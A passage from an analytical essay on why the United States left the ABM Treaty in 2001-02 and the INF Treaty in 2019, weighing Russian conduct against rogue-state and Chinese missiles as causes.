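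Russia became more flexible in September, when its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said it could accept changes that did not weaken the treaty's main part, which he defined as the ban on deploying a national missile defence. Russia would therefore consider looser rules on testing, but it had still not offered to permit even Clinton's 100 interceptors.

The plan to leave predated the attacks of 11 September, but the attacks removed much of the opposition to it. Senate Democrats had added a provision to the defence bill barring tests that would violate the treaty unless Congress approved them. They dropped it after the attacks to show unity. Kile notes that public support for higher military spending also removed the budget limits critics had been counting on.

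On 21 October, in Shanghai, Putin proposed letting the United States test for a set period, with Russian observers and some Russian say over the tests, according to Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*. American officials would not accept what they saw as a veto. On 8 November, Bush gave Putin two options by telephone, according to a transcript obtained by the Archive and described in Meduza's *We speak of our friendship* (2026). Either the United States could test freely despite the treaty and share information with Moscow, or, if Russia opposed that, Bush's "only option" was to withdraw. Putin said he would think about it.

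Four days later Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, put much the same choice to Russian officials in New York. The foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, asked how likely she thought Russia was to accept. She said it was a good deal for Russia. The summit that week in Washington and at Bush's ranch in Texas ended without agreement. A senior American official said afterwards that both sides had concluded an ambitious testing programme for a nationwide defence could not fit within a treaty designed to prevent such a defence.

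Putin later said that the Americans had discussed only how "to jointly leave this treaty", while Russia had been ready to modify it. According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Rumsfeld, by then defence secretary again, admitted that most of the year had been spent looking for a way to withdraw together. But the November transcript shows that Bush had also offered to stay in the treaty if Russia stopped enforcing its limits on testing. For Russia that offer was little better than withdrawal, because it would have remained bound while the United States developed the defences the treaty was meant to prevent.

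### Which tests the treaty blocked

Bush's officials said the treaty's limits on testing were the most urgent problem. On 25 October 2001 Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had held back four activities because some lawyers might call them violations. His briefing is in the Acronym Institute's *US Defense Secretary Statement on Missile Defence Tests* (2001).

- An Aegis radar, which the US Navy uses for air defence, would have tracked the target missile in an interception test on 24 October.
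- The same radar would have tracked the interceptor in that test.
- A radar at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California would also have tracked the target.
- The Aegis radar would have tracked a rocket launching a satellite on 14 November.

These were small losses, because the radars would only have gathered data and the interception test could go ahead without them. The Pentagon had already announced on 5 October that it would postpone the test for technical reasons. The Carnegie Endowment's *Missile Test Charade* (2001) notes that missile defence officials told the Senate in June that no test planned for the coming year would violate the treaty. In July they announced that they had added an Aegis ship to one test and would build a test site in Alaska. According to Carnegie, many experts suspected that the officials had made these changes to force a decision on the treaty.

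Boese, in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty* (2001), adds that a Pentagon report that March had found that the Aegis radar could not help intercept long-range missiles. Defence officials said in July that they had told their planners to ignore the treaty when designing tests, which made conflicts with it inevitable. The postponed test took place on 3 December, without the disputed radars, and the interceptor hit its target.

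Two larger conflicts with the treaty were due in 2002. The Pentagon wanted to test air-defence and missile-defence radars together in February and to start building the Alaskan site, including five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, in the spring. Officials called the site a test facility but also said it could provide an emergency defence if a threat appeared, which brought it close to the base for a national defence that the treaty prohibited. Unless Russia agreed to the construction, the United States had to give notice of withdrawal around the end of 2001 if it wanted to build the silos in 2002 without breaking the treaty.

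### The notice of 13 December 2001

The United States sent the same diplomatic note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine (U.S. State Department, *U.S. Diplomatic Notes on ABM Treaty*, 2001). In it, the United States invoked the supreme-interests clause and described the extraordinary events in a single paragraph. It said that since 1972 a number of "state and non-state entities" had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction, and that a number of states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. The United States had therefore concluded that it must develop, test and deploy defences of its territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

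The note makes no accusation against Russia and describes the relationship as "cooperative rather than adversarial". Some American officials had argued that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk broke it, but the Soviets then agreed to dismantle the radar. By 2001 the United States had no current complaint that could support a claim of material breach, so it had to base its case on non-parties.

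The note names no country, although officials had spoken for years about North Korea, Iran and Iraq. It also treats terrorists and states as a single threat. According to the note, it was clear and had "recently been demonstrated" that some of these groups and states would use such weapons against the United States. The September attackers had used airliners, and the FBI later attributed that autumn's anthrax letters to a scientist at an American army laboratory. A missile defence could have stopped neither attack. Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, connected terrorism to missiles by arguing that terrorists and some of their supporters wanted to deliver "death and destruction to our doorstep via missile".

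Joseph Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, doubted that these threats jeopardised America's supreme interests, which the clause required for withdrawal. He said the point would make a "nice legal argument" but conceded that it might not stop the president. Nobody could overrule the withdrawing state, as the lawyers debating the clause that summer had mostly expected.

### The case for leaving and the case for waiting

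The United States had relied on fear of retaliation to deter the Soviet Union. Supporters of withdrawal first argued that some of the new missile states might not respond to threats in the same way. Critics answered that even a brutal government wants to survive, and that the United States could tell where a missile was launched from.

Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, argued that missile defence would be useful even against a rational enemy. If Iraq invaded a neighbour again and had a few missiles that could reach American cities, it would not want to fire them, but it would hope that they kept the United States out of the war. Even an imperfect defence would make an American president freer to intervene and give Iraq less reason to expect that its missiles would protect it. A senior Pentagon official under Clinton had made the same case in 1999, and the Rumsfeld Commission had also thought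 that these states wanted missiles partly to keep American forces out of their regions. This is a better argument than the one about mad dictators, though it gives other countries a reason to worry about what the United States would do if it were freer to intervene.

Supporters of withdrawal could also point to the treaty's text. It banned any defence of the national territory, however small, as well as the sea-, air- and space-based systems that many engineers thought most promising. Clinton's interceptors were designed to hit warheads in space, where an attacker can surround them with decoys. A system that struck missiles during launch would avoid that problem, but the United States could not legally develop one at sea or in the air. An agreement with Russia to permit individual tests would have given Moscow continuing influence over a programme meant to defend against other countries.

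The critics' best reply was that the United States could leave on six months' notice whenever it had a system worth deploying, so it lost little by waiting. The Cato Institute's *Don't Leave ABM Treaty Yet* argued that a limited defence might eventually require withdrawal, but that even the most mature elements were still in early testing. Lisbeth Gronlund, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, also called withdrawal unnecessary in the near future, according to the Arms Control Association. Senators Biden and Carl Levin pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a long-range missile attack the "least likely" threat to American security.

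The evidence favours the critics on the 2001 tests, which needed at most trivial help from the disputed radars. It is less clear for 2002. Work in Alaska was due within months, and Congress had put about $600 million into systems to hit missiles soon after launch, including a laser carried on an aircraft. The treaty allowed early research on such a laser but barred testing one from the air against long-range missiles. The critics could say that neither project was urgent while North Korea had no intercontinental missile, and it did not test one until 2017. A supporter would reply that nobody could have known in 2001 that it would take that long.

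### Russia's response and the end of START II

Putin spoke on Russian television the same day. He called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long had the means to overcome missile defences. He told the *Financial Times* that neither terrorists nor rogue states had strategic missiles or were ever likely to have them. Sergei Ivanov called the planned American defence a "myth" and said it would be senseless to waste money on an arms race.

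Others in Moscow were angrier. Vladimir Lukin, a former ambassador to Washington, complained in PBS NewsHour's *U.S. to Withdraw From 1972 Anti-Ballistic Treaty* (2001) that the Americans had accepted enormous Russian help in Afghanistan and then announced their exit. According to Kile, many in the political and military elite felt the loss of prestige keenly because Russia could do so little in reply. But Putin wanted economic growth and a larger role in European security, and both required good relations with Washington. He may also have expected that a mild response would earn him a formal treaty on offensive weapons.

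Before the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Bush pledged to cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. He preferred to do so without a treaty, but on 24 May 2002 he and Putin signed the Moscow Treaty, which required both countries to reach that range by the end of 2012. The treaty had no verification measures of its own and let each side decide which warheads to keep on which missiles.

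Russia responded to the American withdrawal by abandoning START II. That treaty, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, which were the core of Russia's force and the weapons American planners most feared in a first strike. When the Russian parliament approved it in April 2000, it wrote into the law that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would entitle Russia to leave START II. In March 2001 Putin compared the ABM Treaty to an axle holding several other security agreements together. The American withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II.

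START II was already stalled when Bush took office, and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty ended any chance of reviving it. START II had never entered into force because Russia also required the US Senate to approve several agreements from 1997, including one that recognised four former Soviet states as parties to the ABM Treaty. Clinton never submitted these agreements, knowing that opponents of the ABM Treaty would try to defeat them. Russia had warned that more than 30 other agreements could collapse too, but by the end of 2001 it had left none of them.

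A limited defence threatened China's small force of long-range missiles more than it threatened Russia's, but China reacted quietly. Its officials referred to the opinion of the majority of states. On 29 November the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, to support preserving the treaty. American allies said little in public, which one European diplomat attributed more to resignation than to agreement.

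### Did rogue-state missiles cause the exit?

The outside threat had grown since 1972, when none of the three states had a long-range missile programme. But in December 2001 they still had no missiles that could reach the American mainland, so x in the earlier inequality was zero for missiles of that range. The number that American officials expected had risen, as had the harm they feared from each one. China already had about 20 missiles that could reach the mainland, but the administration insisted that its defences were not aimed at China.

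The treaty barred the response that the United States had chosen, a missile defence covering the whole country. It allowed defences against shorter-range missiles, which could protect troops and allies, and 100 interceptors in North Dakota. But the North Dakota site was badly placed to defend Alaska and Hawaii, the states that North Korea was likely to be able to reach first. The permitted defences left much of the threat to be met by deterrence alone. The treaty would have blocked a working national defence, but the United States had none to deploy in 2001.

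Clinton made a serious offer to amend the treaty, but Russia refused it. By late 2001 Russia was ready to discuss testing, but the United States no longer wanted a treaty that limited it. Their positions on deployment never overlapped, so more patience in 2001 would probably have preserved the treaty for only a few more years. The United States had also been negotiating directly with North Korea, one of the non-parties. North Korea had suspended long-range missile tests in September 1999 during the talks, and the Clinton administration came close to a deal on its missile programme. Bush suspended the talks in March 2001. A government mainly concerned with North Korea's missiles had good reason to continue the talks before giving up a treaty with Russia.

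The timing of the opposition is the best evidence of other motives. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group in Washington, urged the United States in the early 1990s to abandon or replace the treaty because Russia was no longer an enemy, in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*. In 1995, three years before the Rumsfeld Commission and the Taepodong launch, a Heritage study group recommended overturning it, as the foundation recalled in *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*. Conservatives had disliked the treaty since at least the 1980s, when President Reagan wanted a shield against Soviet missiles. Many of them objected on principle to leaving Americans undefended, whoever owned the missiles.

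Russian restraint had also become less valuable to the United States. The treaty had been most useful when the Soviet Union could afford to build large defences and thousands of extra missiles. By 2001 Russia could afford neither, so the United States expected to keep most of the benefit without the treaty. This helps to explain why it left over a few missiles that did not yet exist, after staying in for three decades despite China's arsenal. The administration used the rogue-state threat as its legal ground for leaving, and the 1998 launch won over many Democrats who would otherwise never have voted for a national missile defence. Without the launch, Bush's team would probably still have tried to leave, but it would have met much more resistance in Congress.

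## Leaving the INF Treaty, with Chinese missiles as a reason, 1987 to 2019

The United States left the ABM Treaty over missiles that did not yet exist, but by the time it left the INF Treaty in 2019, China, which had never been a party, had built well over a thousand ground-launched missiles of the kind the treaty barred the United States and Russia from having. Russia had also begun to violate the treaty, so American officials had two explanations for leaving and did not always give the same one.

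### What the treaty banned

The treaty covered ballistic and cruise missiles fired from land. A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns out early and then falls in an arc towards its target, while a cruise missile flies low on small wings under engine power. NTI's *INF Treaty Text* defines "intermediate-range" as more than 1,000 km and up to 5,500 km, and "shorter-range" as 500 to 1,000 km. The United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their missiles in both range classes, and neither could produce or flight-test replacements.

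The ban covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, as Steven Pifer, a former American diplomat, told the House Armed Services Committee (2014). In the 1980s both governments cared mainly about the nuclear ones. Including conventional missiles mattered more once guidance had improved enough for a conventional warhead to hit a runway or a ship. The treaty exempted missiles launched from aircraft or at sea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. This suited the United States, which had the stronger navy.

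By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Pifer thought Gorbachev accepted these unequal cuts partly because the Soviet build-up had only increased the nuclear threat to the Soviet Union, at a time when its economy was under strain. The treaty let each side inspect the other's missile sites for 13 years, until 2001.

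An earlier version of the treaty would have allowed some missiles in Asia. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in outline to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe and let each country keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet Union in Asia and the United States on its own territory. Japan and China did not want Soviet missiles to stay in Asia. The missiles were also mobile, so the Soviet Union could have driven them back west in a crisis. In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban instead. Thirty years later, American commanders worried about China had reason to regret that the ban covered Asia.

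### China's missile force

When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, China already had a few dozen missiles in the banned range. It had deployed the DF-3, a nuclear missile with a range of nearly 3,000 km, since the early 1970s. Jim Thomas of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence institute, therefore gave too late a date when he told Congress that China began its first intermediate-range programme at about the time of the signing. The DF-3 took hours to fuel and was too inaccurate for a conventional warhead. Its successor, the DF-21, used solid fuel and moved by road. Thomas noted that it closely resembled the Pershing II, an American missile that the treaty had banned.

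During the 1990s China began to build conventional missiles in large numbers, at first for use against Taiwan. In 2005 the Pentagon estimated that China had 650 to 730 short-range ballistic missiles opposite the island and was adding about 100 a year. China then built missiles that could reach American bases in Japan, aircraft carriers and eventually Guam, an American island territory about 3,000 km from the Chinese coast. The numbers below come from the Pentagon's 2019 report to Congress on China's armed forces.

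| Class and range | Examples | Main targets | Launchers | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic, 300 to 1,000 km | DF-11, DF-15, DF-16 | Taiwan | 250 | 750 to 1,500 |
| Medium-range ballistic, 1,000 to 3,000 km | DF-21 | Bases in Japan and South Korea, ships | 150 | 150 to 450 |
| Intermediate-range ballistic, 3,000 to 5,500 km | DF-26 | Guam, ships | 80 | 80 to 160 |
| Ground-launched cruise, over 1,500 km | CJ-10 | Bases across the region | 90 | 270 to 540 |
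| Intercontinental, over 5,500 km | DF-5, DF-31 | The American mainland | 90 | 90 |

The best-known summary of this force is in *Statement of Admiral Harry B. Harris Jr* (2017), written testimony to the Senate by the commander of American forces in the Pacific. It put the force at more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95 per cent of which would have violated the treaty if China had signed it. The share is similar in the Pentagon's table, which lists 1,340 to 2,740 missiles, all but 90 of them (the intercontinental ones) at least roughly within the banned range. That makes 93 to 97 per cent, a slight overstatement because some of the oldest DF-11s fly less than 500 km. An analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, also found 95 per cent, according to Defense News' *China could lose 95% of ballistic, cruise missiles under strategic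 arms control* (2020).

John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, gave a much lower figure in Moscow in October 2018, telling reporters that between a third and a half of China's ballistic missile capability would violate the treaty (Interfax's *U.S. National Security Advisor John Bolton* (2018)). His figure leaves out cruise missiles, but that does not explain the gap, because more than 90 per cent of China's ballistic missiles alone would violate the treaty. Bolton may have been counting launchers, and only those for ranges above 1,000 km, which on the Pentagon's numbers would be 230 of 570 ballistic launchers, or 40 per cent. The treaty also covered missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 km, so Harris's figure is the better guide to what China would have had to give up.

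The danger to the United States depended on what the missiles could do in a war over Taiwan, which neither percentage measures. American forces would have to arrive by sea and air, and Thomas expected China to use its conventional missiles early. A first wave could crater runways in Japan and destroy aircraft on the ground, while anti-ship missiles kept carriers so far away that their aircraft could barely reach the fighting. Evan Montgomery, an American defence analyst, told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2015 that China's missile arsenal was a major reason the American conventional advantage in the region was eroding.

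The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the INF Treaty* objected that none of this was relevant to the treaty's purpose, which was nuclear stability between the two countries with more than 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. China had no nuclear force that could upset a balance heavily in America's favour. This is a good answer to fears of Chinese nuclear superiority, but it doesn't address Montgomery's worry about conventional missiles, which the treaty banned along with nuclear ones.

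### Russia's complaint about the same missiles

Russian officials cited China's missiles as a reason to leave the treaty well before American officials did. Their case was at least as good, since Russia shares a border of more than 4,000 km with China and had a far weaker navy and air force than the United States to make up for the lack of land-based missiles. Sergei Ivanov, the Russian defence minister, raised the possibility of withdrawal with Donald Rumsfeld in early 2005. In *An Emerging China-Russia Axis*, testimony to a congressional commission, Pranay Vaddi (2019) records that Ivanov called Russia's adherence a "mistake", cited China as a worrying owner of the missiles the treaty banned, and said they would be "quite useful" to have.

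In February 2007 Vladimir Putin raised the complaint at a security conference in Munich. He listed North Korea, South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries with missiles that only Russia and the United States had renounced. He left out China, which had the most of these missiles, presumably because he wanted good relations with it. In Moscow that October, he told the American secretaries of state and defence that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless other countries joined.

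Two weeks later, in a joint statement at the UN General Assembly, the United States and Russia reaffirmed the treaty and invited other countries to discuss making it global by renouncing the same missiles. In February 2008 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, presented an outline of a worldwide agreement at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing negotiating body in Geneva. Bolton said in Moscow that American officials had been considering a broader treaty since 2004 and that every attempt had failed.

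No country joined, because the United States and Russia were asking others to give up missiles they relied on and offering little in return. The two had already destroyed their own missiles in the banned range, which they had given up twenty years before, and would have kept their intercontinental missiles, bombers and submarines. India and Pakistan would have lost the missiles that could reach each other's cities, and Iran had no modern air force to use in place of its missiles. Neither Washington nor Moscow offered security guarantees or limits on other weapons, or set a date by which it would leave the treaty if the talks failed.

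The failure left Russia with the same choice the United States would face later. Russia could have given six months' notice and left openly, but the United States would then have been free to put missiles back in Europe, a few minutes' flight from Moscow. According to American officials, Russia chose to stay in the treaty and build a banned missile in secret.

### The 9M729 dispute

In a 2015 speech that Bolton later read out in Moscow, Rose Gottemoeller, the Obama administration's chief arms control official, said Russia had begun testing a ground-launched cruise missile at banned ranges in 2008. She said the United States had raised this with Moscow in May 2013. The State Department found Russia in violation in 2014 and repeated the finding in its reports for years. For most of that time it did not name the missile in public, and Russian officials said they did not know which one the Americans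 meant. In late 2017 the United States identified it as the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8.

Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, explained in November 2018 how Russia had concealed the violation. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well beyond 500 km, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances under 500 km. Either test might have been legal by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a long-range missile that it could fire from a mobile launcher on land.

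By early 2017 Russia had moved from testing the missile to deploying it. General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed this to the House Armed Services Committee that March. He said he did not expect Russia to return to compliance without pressure from the United States and other countries (WGBH, *U.S. Confirms Russian Missile Deployment Violates Nuclear Treaty. Now What*, 2017). The Kremlin rejected the accusation. According to Chin's *US to Suspend INF Treaty Obligations* (2019), by January 2019 Western officials counted four battalions with nearly 100 missiles, and the United States put the missile's range at up to 2,500 km.

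Russia replied that the missile could not fly as far as 500 km, or about 310 miles (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Citing Russia breach, U.S. to exit*). In January 2019 its defence ministry showed journalists and foreign attachés a launcher and a missile container near Moscow and gave the maximum range as 480 km, but American officials stayed away. Seeing the launcher and container could not have settled the matter, because a cruise missile's range depends on its engine and fuel, and neither side had had a right to inspect since 2001.

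Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty (The Washington Times, 2018). It said that American armed drones were in effect banned cruise missiles, that target missiles used in American defence tests were illegal, and that the launchers at an American missile defence site in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States denied all three accusations. The complaint about launchers had the most substance, because the site used a version of the Mark 41, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships, and the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mark 41 on land two weeks after the treaty ended. But there is no evidence that it did this, or put cruise missiles at the site, while the treaty was in force.

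The United States never published the flight data behind its finding. It did share intelligence with NATO's other members, and in December 2018 they declared that the 9M729 violated the treaty. European governments had the most to lose if the treaty collapsed, so their agreement is good evidence that the Americans were right.

### Whether the United States needed missiles on land

Harris made the case against the treaty at a Senate hearing on 27 April 2017. Senator Tom Cotton asked him how many missiles he had in the banned range. "I have none, sir," Harris replied (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on United States Pacific Command*, 2017). In his written statement, he said the United States had "no comparable capability" to China's missile force because it kept to the treaty.

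Harris's answer was true only of land-based missiles. Earlier in the same hearing, he had mentioned that the submarine USS *Michigan* was visiting Busan, in South Korea. That type of submarine can carry up to 154 Tomahawk missiles, each with a range of about 1,600 km. Harris acknowledged that the treaty exempted such missiles. He also said the United States could not fairly criticise China for ignoring a treaty it had never signed. He told Cotton that he would never recommend leaving unilaterally, because the treaty limited nuclear weapons, but that he thought the United States should consider renegotiating it.

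Selva had gone further in a written answer after the House hearing in March. A congressman asked which military requirements the United States could not meet because of the treaty, and Selva replied, "There are no military requirements we cannot currently satisfy." He said American forces needed to hit targets at those distances but did not have to do it from the ground. He added that ground-based missiles would give commanders more flexibility and allow strikes on a larger scale, and that a major geopolitical shift could create a need that the treaty would keep the United States from meeting. In July he told senators that the United States could also respond to the Russian violation without breaking the treaty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Can Respond to Russian Violations Without Breaking INF Treaty*.

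Harris and Selva were both right. Harris compared American and Chinese stocks of one type of weapon, while Selva asked whether American forces could hit their targets by any means. Selva's question is the one that matters for judging a treaty, but the answer could change as Chinese missiles threaten more of the ships and airfields he was relying on.

| | Mobile launchers on land | Ships and submarines | Aircraft |
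|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cheap launchers, though ballistic missiles are expensive | Very expensive, but useful for many other tasks | Expensive, but useful for many other tasks |
| Survivability | Can move and hide, within a limited area | Submarines are very hard to find, surface ships less so | Vulnerable at their bases |
| Reloading | Within hours, from nearby stocks | Normally requires a trip to port | Within hours, if the base still works |
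| Host country | Needed everywhere except American territory | Not needed for firing | Needed for short-range aircraft, not for bombers flying from America |

The clearest advantage of land-based launchers was that they could be reloaded faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a destroyer carries 30 missiles for land targets and needs ten days to sail to port, reload and return. Over a long war, it fires an average of three a day. A truck that carries four missiles and reloads in half a day can fire eight a day for as long as its stocks last. The destroyer also needs launch tubes for the interceptors that protect it, so each extra land-attack missile it carries leaves it less well defended.

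Mobile launchers are also hard to destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. Ground-launched ballistic missiles also offered speed, covering 1,600 km in about ten minutes, while a Tomahawk cruise missile takes nearly two hours. The United States had no conventional ballistic missile of that range on its ships or aircraft, and the cruise missiles the treaty permitted there were a poor substitute against a Chinese launcher that was about to move.

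Advocates of land-based missiles compared the cost of a truck with that of a warship, although the United States already owned the warships and would keep them for other reasons. A fairer comparison would weigh the cost of the truck, its crew, base and defences against the value of the other work a ship could no longer do if it carried more land-attack missiles. No public estimate in 2018 settled that question, and the answer would have depended on whether the Pentagon bought cheap cruise missiles or expensive ballistic ones.

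The biggest difficulty was where to put the launchers. The United States could have put them on Guam without a foreign government's consent, but a land-based Tomahawk there could not have reached China. Every closer site belonged to another country. When Trump announced his plan to leave, no country had said it would accept the missiles, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (2018). A government that agreed would become a target for Chinese missiles and could expect economic pressure from China, as South Korea had faced when it accepted an American missile defence battery in 2017. Without a host, leaving the treaty would have given American commanders little they could use against China.

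### From announcement to exit, October 2018 to August 2019

In December 2017 the Trump administration announced a plan of diplomatic, economic and military pressure to bring Russia back into compliance. The military part included research on a new ground-launched cruise missile, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not flight-test it. Congress had required the Pentagon to start such a programme, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019). Because of this plan, the president's decision to leave ten months later surprised many observers. *Arms Control Today* reported that it was unclear how much of the plan the administration had carried out, or whether it had offered Russia a way to settle the dispute.

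Trump announced the decision to leave the treaty in Nevada on 20 October 2018. At a rally he said Russia had violated the agreement for years. He told reporters that China's absence from the treaty was one of his reasons, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's *Policy Alert #176* (2018). He said the United States would develop the weapons unless Russia and China both came forward and all three agreed not to. Two days later he said the coming build-up was a warning to China as well as Russia.

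Bolton explained the decision in Moscow on 23 October. He called Russia's violation "a major factor" and also pointed to China, Iran and North Korea, which were free to build what they liked. He described the INF Treaty as a bilateral Cold War treaty in a world where many countries had ballistic missiles, and said it now constrained only the United States. When a reporter asked whether he would still favour leaving if Russia returned to compliance, Bolton did not say, but asked how anyone could persuade Russia to resume obligations it denied breaking.

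European governments were dismayed because they had little warning and wanted more time to press Russia. At NATO headquarters on 4 December, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach of the treaty and gave it 60 days to comply. He added that the United States should not keep ceding a military advantage to China. The delay allowed the allies to present the withdrawal as a response to Russia. By February, NATO Secretary-General Jens Stoltenberg could say that all the allies supported the withdrawal.

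The formal documents left China out. Trump's statement of 1 February 2019 dealt with Russia's 9M729 missile, though he also complained that the United States could not be the only country bound by the treaty. The next day's notice, as the State Department described it, cited Russia alone. According to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the treaty would end unless Russia destroyed every 9M729, along with its launchers and equipment, during the notice period. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump to Withdraw the United States* (2019) cited nearly six years of diplomacy with Russia and more than 30 meetings.

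The administration had good reasons to name only Russia. Russia's breach let it suspend its obligations at once, which China's missiles could not have done. Naming only Russia also kept the allies together, since few European governments would have given up a treaty that protected them for the sake of the military balance in the Pacific. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, complained at Munich that February that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe" and left the Europeans sitting there, but she thought Russia's violations had made the treaty's end unavoidable.

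Putin suspended Russia's participation on 2 February and promised a matching response. Russia destroyed no missiles, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The American statement that day, reposted by Equipo Nizkor as *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty on August 2, 2019* (2019), held Russia "solely responsible". The United States had no missile ready to deploy. A senior official had said in February that the country had not developed one while the treaty was in force, so it did not plan to field any immediately.

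### Why China refused to join

The Trump administration said it was open to a wider treaty that included China. China's foreign ministry opposed what it called the "multilateralization" of the INF Treaty and urged the United States and Russia to keep the existing one. Bolton said he would probably think the same if he lived in Beijing, since the treaty kept American missiles away from China and required nothing of China in return.

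To join the INF Treaty, China would have had to destroy more than 1,200 missiles even on the Pentagon's lowest estimate, while the United States had none of that kind left to destroy. Under the 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more missiles than the United States, but the United States still destroyed 846. It would have had to offer China something else, such as limits on sea- and air-launched missiles or on missile defences, and it offered neither. Some supporters of withdrawal thought new American missiles in Asia would give China a reason to negotiate, as those in Europe had done for the Soviet Union. That argument has some force, though the European deployment depended on several allies agreeing to host the missiles.

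Chinese officials also had a broader objection, which Vaddi traces to the difference in the size of nuclear arsenals. China had fewer than 300 warheads in 2019, while the United States and Russia each had several thousand. China saw no reason to accept limits before the two largest powers had made much deeper cuts. It also distrusted American intentions, citing the missile defence battery in South Korea, conventional weapons that might destroy its small nuclear force, and American refusals to discuss Chinese arms control proposals. Vaddi thought these obstacles would outlast the INF Treaty.

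### How much China's missiles explain

China's arsenal in the banned range had grown from a few dozen missiles when the treaty was signed to well over a thousand. Much of that growth came before 2010, however, and Presidents Bush and Obama both kept the United States in the treaty during it. The later additions alarmed American commanders more. China fielded its first anti-ship ballistic missile around 2010, and in 2015 it paraded the DF-26, which could reach Guam.

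The treaty still allowed the United States to counter most of this threat from the sea and the air, so the unanswered share in the earlier inequality was modest. That share was rising because the new Chinese missiles threatened the ships and airfields the United States would use to respond. Leaving the treaty would reduce the share only if the United States also had a new missile and a country to host it, and in 2019 it had neither.

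The United States also did not try hard to change the treaty. The 2007 call for new members was vague, and there is no public record of a formal American proposal to permit missiles only in Asia. Russia might have been interested, given its own worries about China. But such a proposal would have revived the old objection that either country could fly mobile launchers from Asia to Europe in a crisis. After 2014, offering Russia looser rules would also have looked like a reward for cheating.

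Some of the officials who decided to leave had wanted to do so for years. In August 2011 Bolton and Paula DeSutter, who had overseen treaty compliance under Bush, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the United States should either widen the treaty or abandon it, because it did not limit the missiles of Iran, China and others. The United States did not publicly accuse Russia of a violation until nearly three years later. Bolton had also helped take the United States out of the ABM Treaty. He became national security adviser in April 2018, and Trump announced the exit from the INF Treaty six months later.

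If Russia had been complying, Bolton might still have tried to leave the treaty over China, but he would have had few allies. His record supports the view that China was the real cause and Russia the pretext, and *The US breaks free of its nuclear treaty with Russia*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, argued that Washington's main target was Beijing. But Harris, the commander with most to gain from new missiles, opposed leaving unilaterally, and Selva saw no unmet need. A president who wanted to leave over China alone would have had to persuade Congress and NATO to release Russia from its limits because of a threat that American ships and aircraft could largely counter.

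The official account, that Russia's breach was reason enough to leave, fits the withdrawal notice, the diplomacy and NATO's position, but it doesn't fully explain the timing. The Obama administration announced the same breach in 2014 and stayed in the treaty for the rest of its term. Leaving did not remove Russia's 9M729 missiles, and it made them legal. The United States could also have suspended its own obligations without giving notice to withdraw, keeping the treaty formally alive in case Russia changed course. It had less reason to do so because many in Washington wanted missiles banned by the treaty for use against China anyway.

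More likely, neither reason would have been enough alone. Russia's cheating had removed most of what the United States got from the treaty, so even a modest disadvantage in the Pacific was enough to outweigh what remained. Both problems existed by 2014, yet Obama stayed in the treaty. By 2018, Russia had deployed the missile it had previously only been testing, and the White House had an adviser who had argued against the treaty since 2011. The Russian breach probably mattered more than the Chinese missiles, because if Russia had been complying, leaving would have ended a real restraint on its forces.

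China's missiles may also have weakened the treaty from the Russian side. Vaddi notes that Russia might have begun work on the 9M729 in the same years that Ivanov was complaining about China. If so, China's missiles helped push Russia into cheating, which then drove the United States out. But the deployments fit this explanation poorly, because three of the four bases named in Western press reports in early 2019 were west of the Urals, where the missiles threatened Europe and not China. Russia may have wanted the missile for use against both, and it has never admitted breaking the treaty.

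## What the two withdrawals achieved, 2002 to 2026

A state that leaves a treaty because of a non-party's weapons still has to build systems to counter them, and its former partner also becomes free to build what the treaty restricted. The United States has been outside the ABM Treaty for 24 years and the INF Treaty for seven, long enough to compare what it has built with its stated aims.

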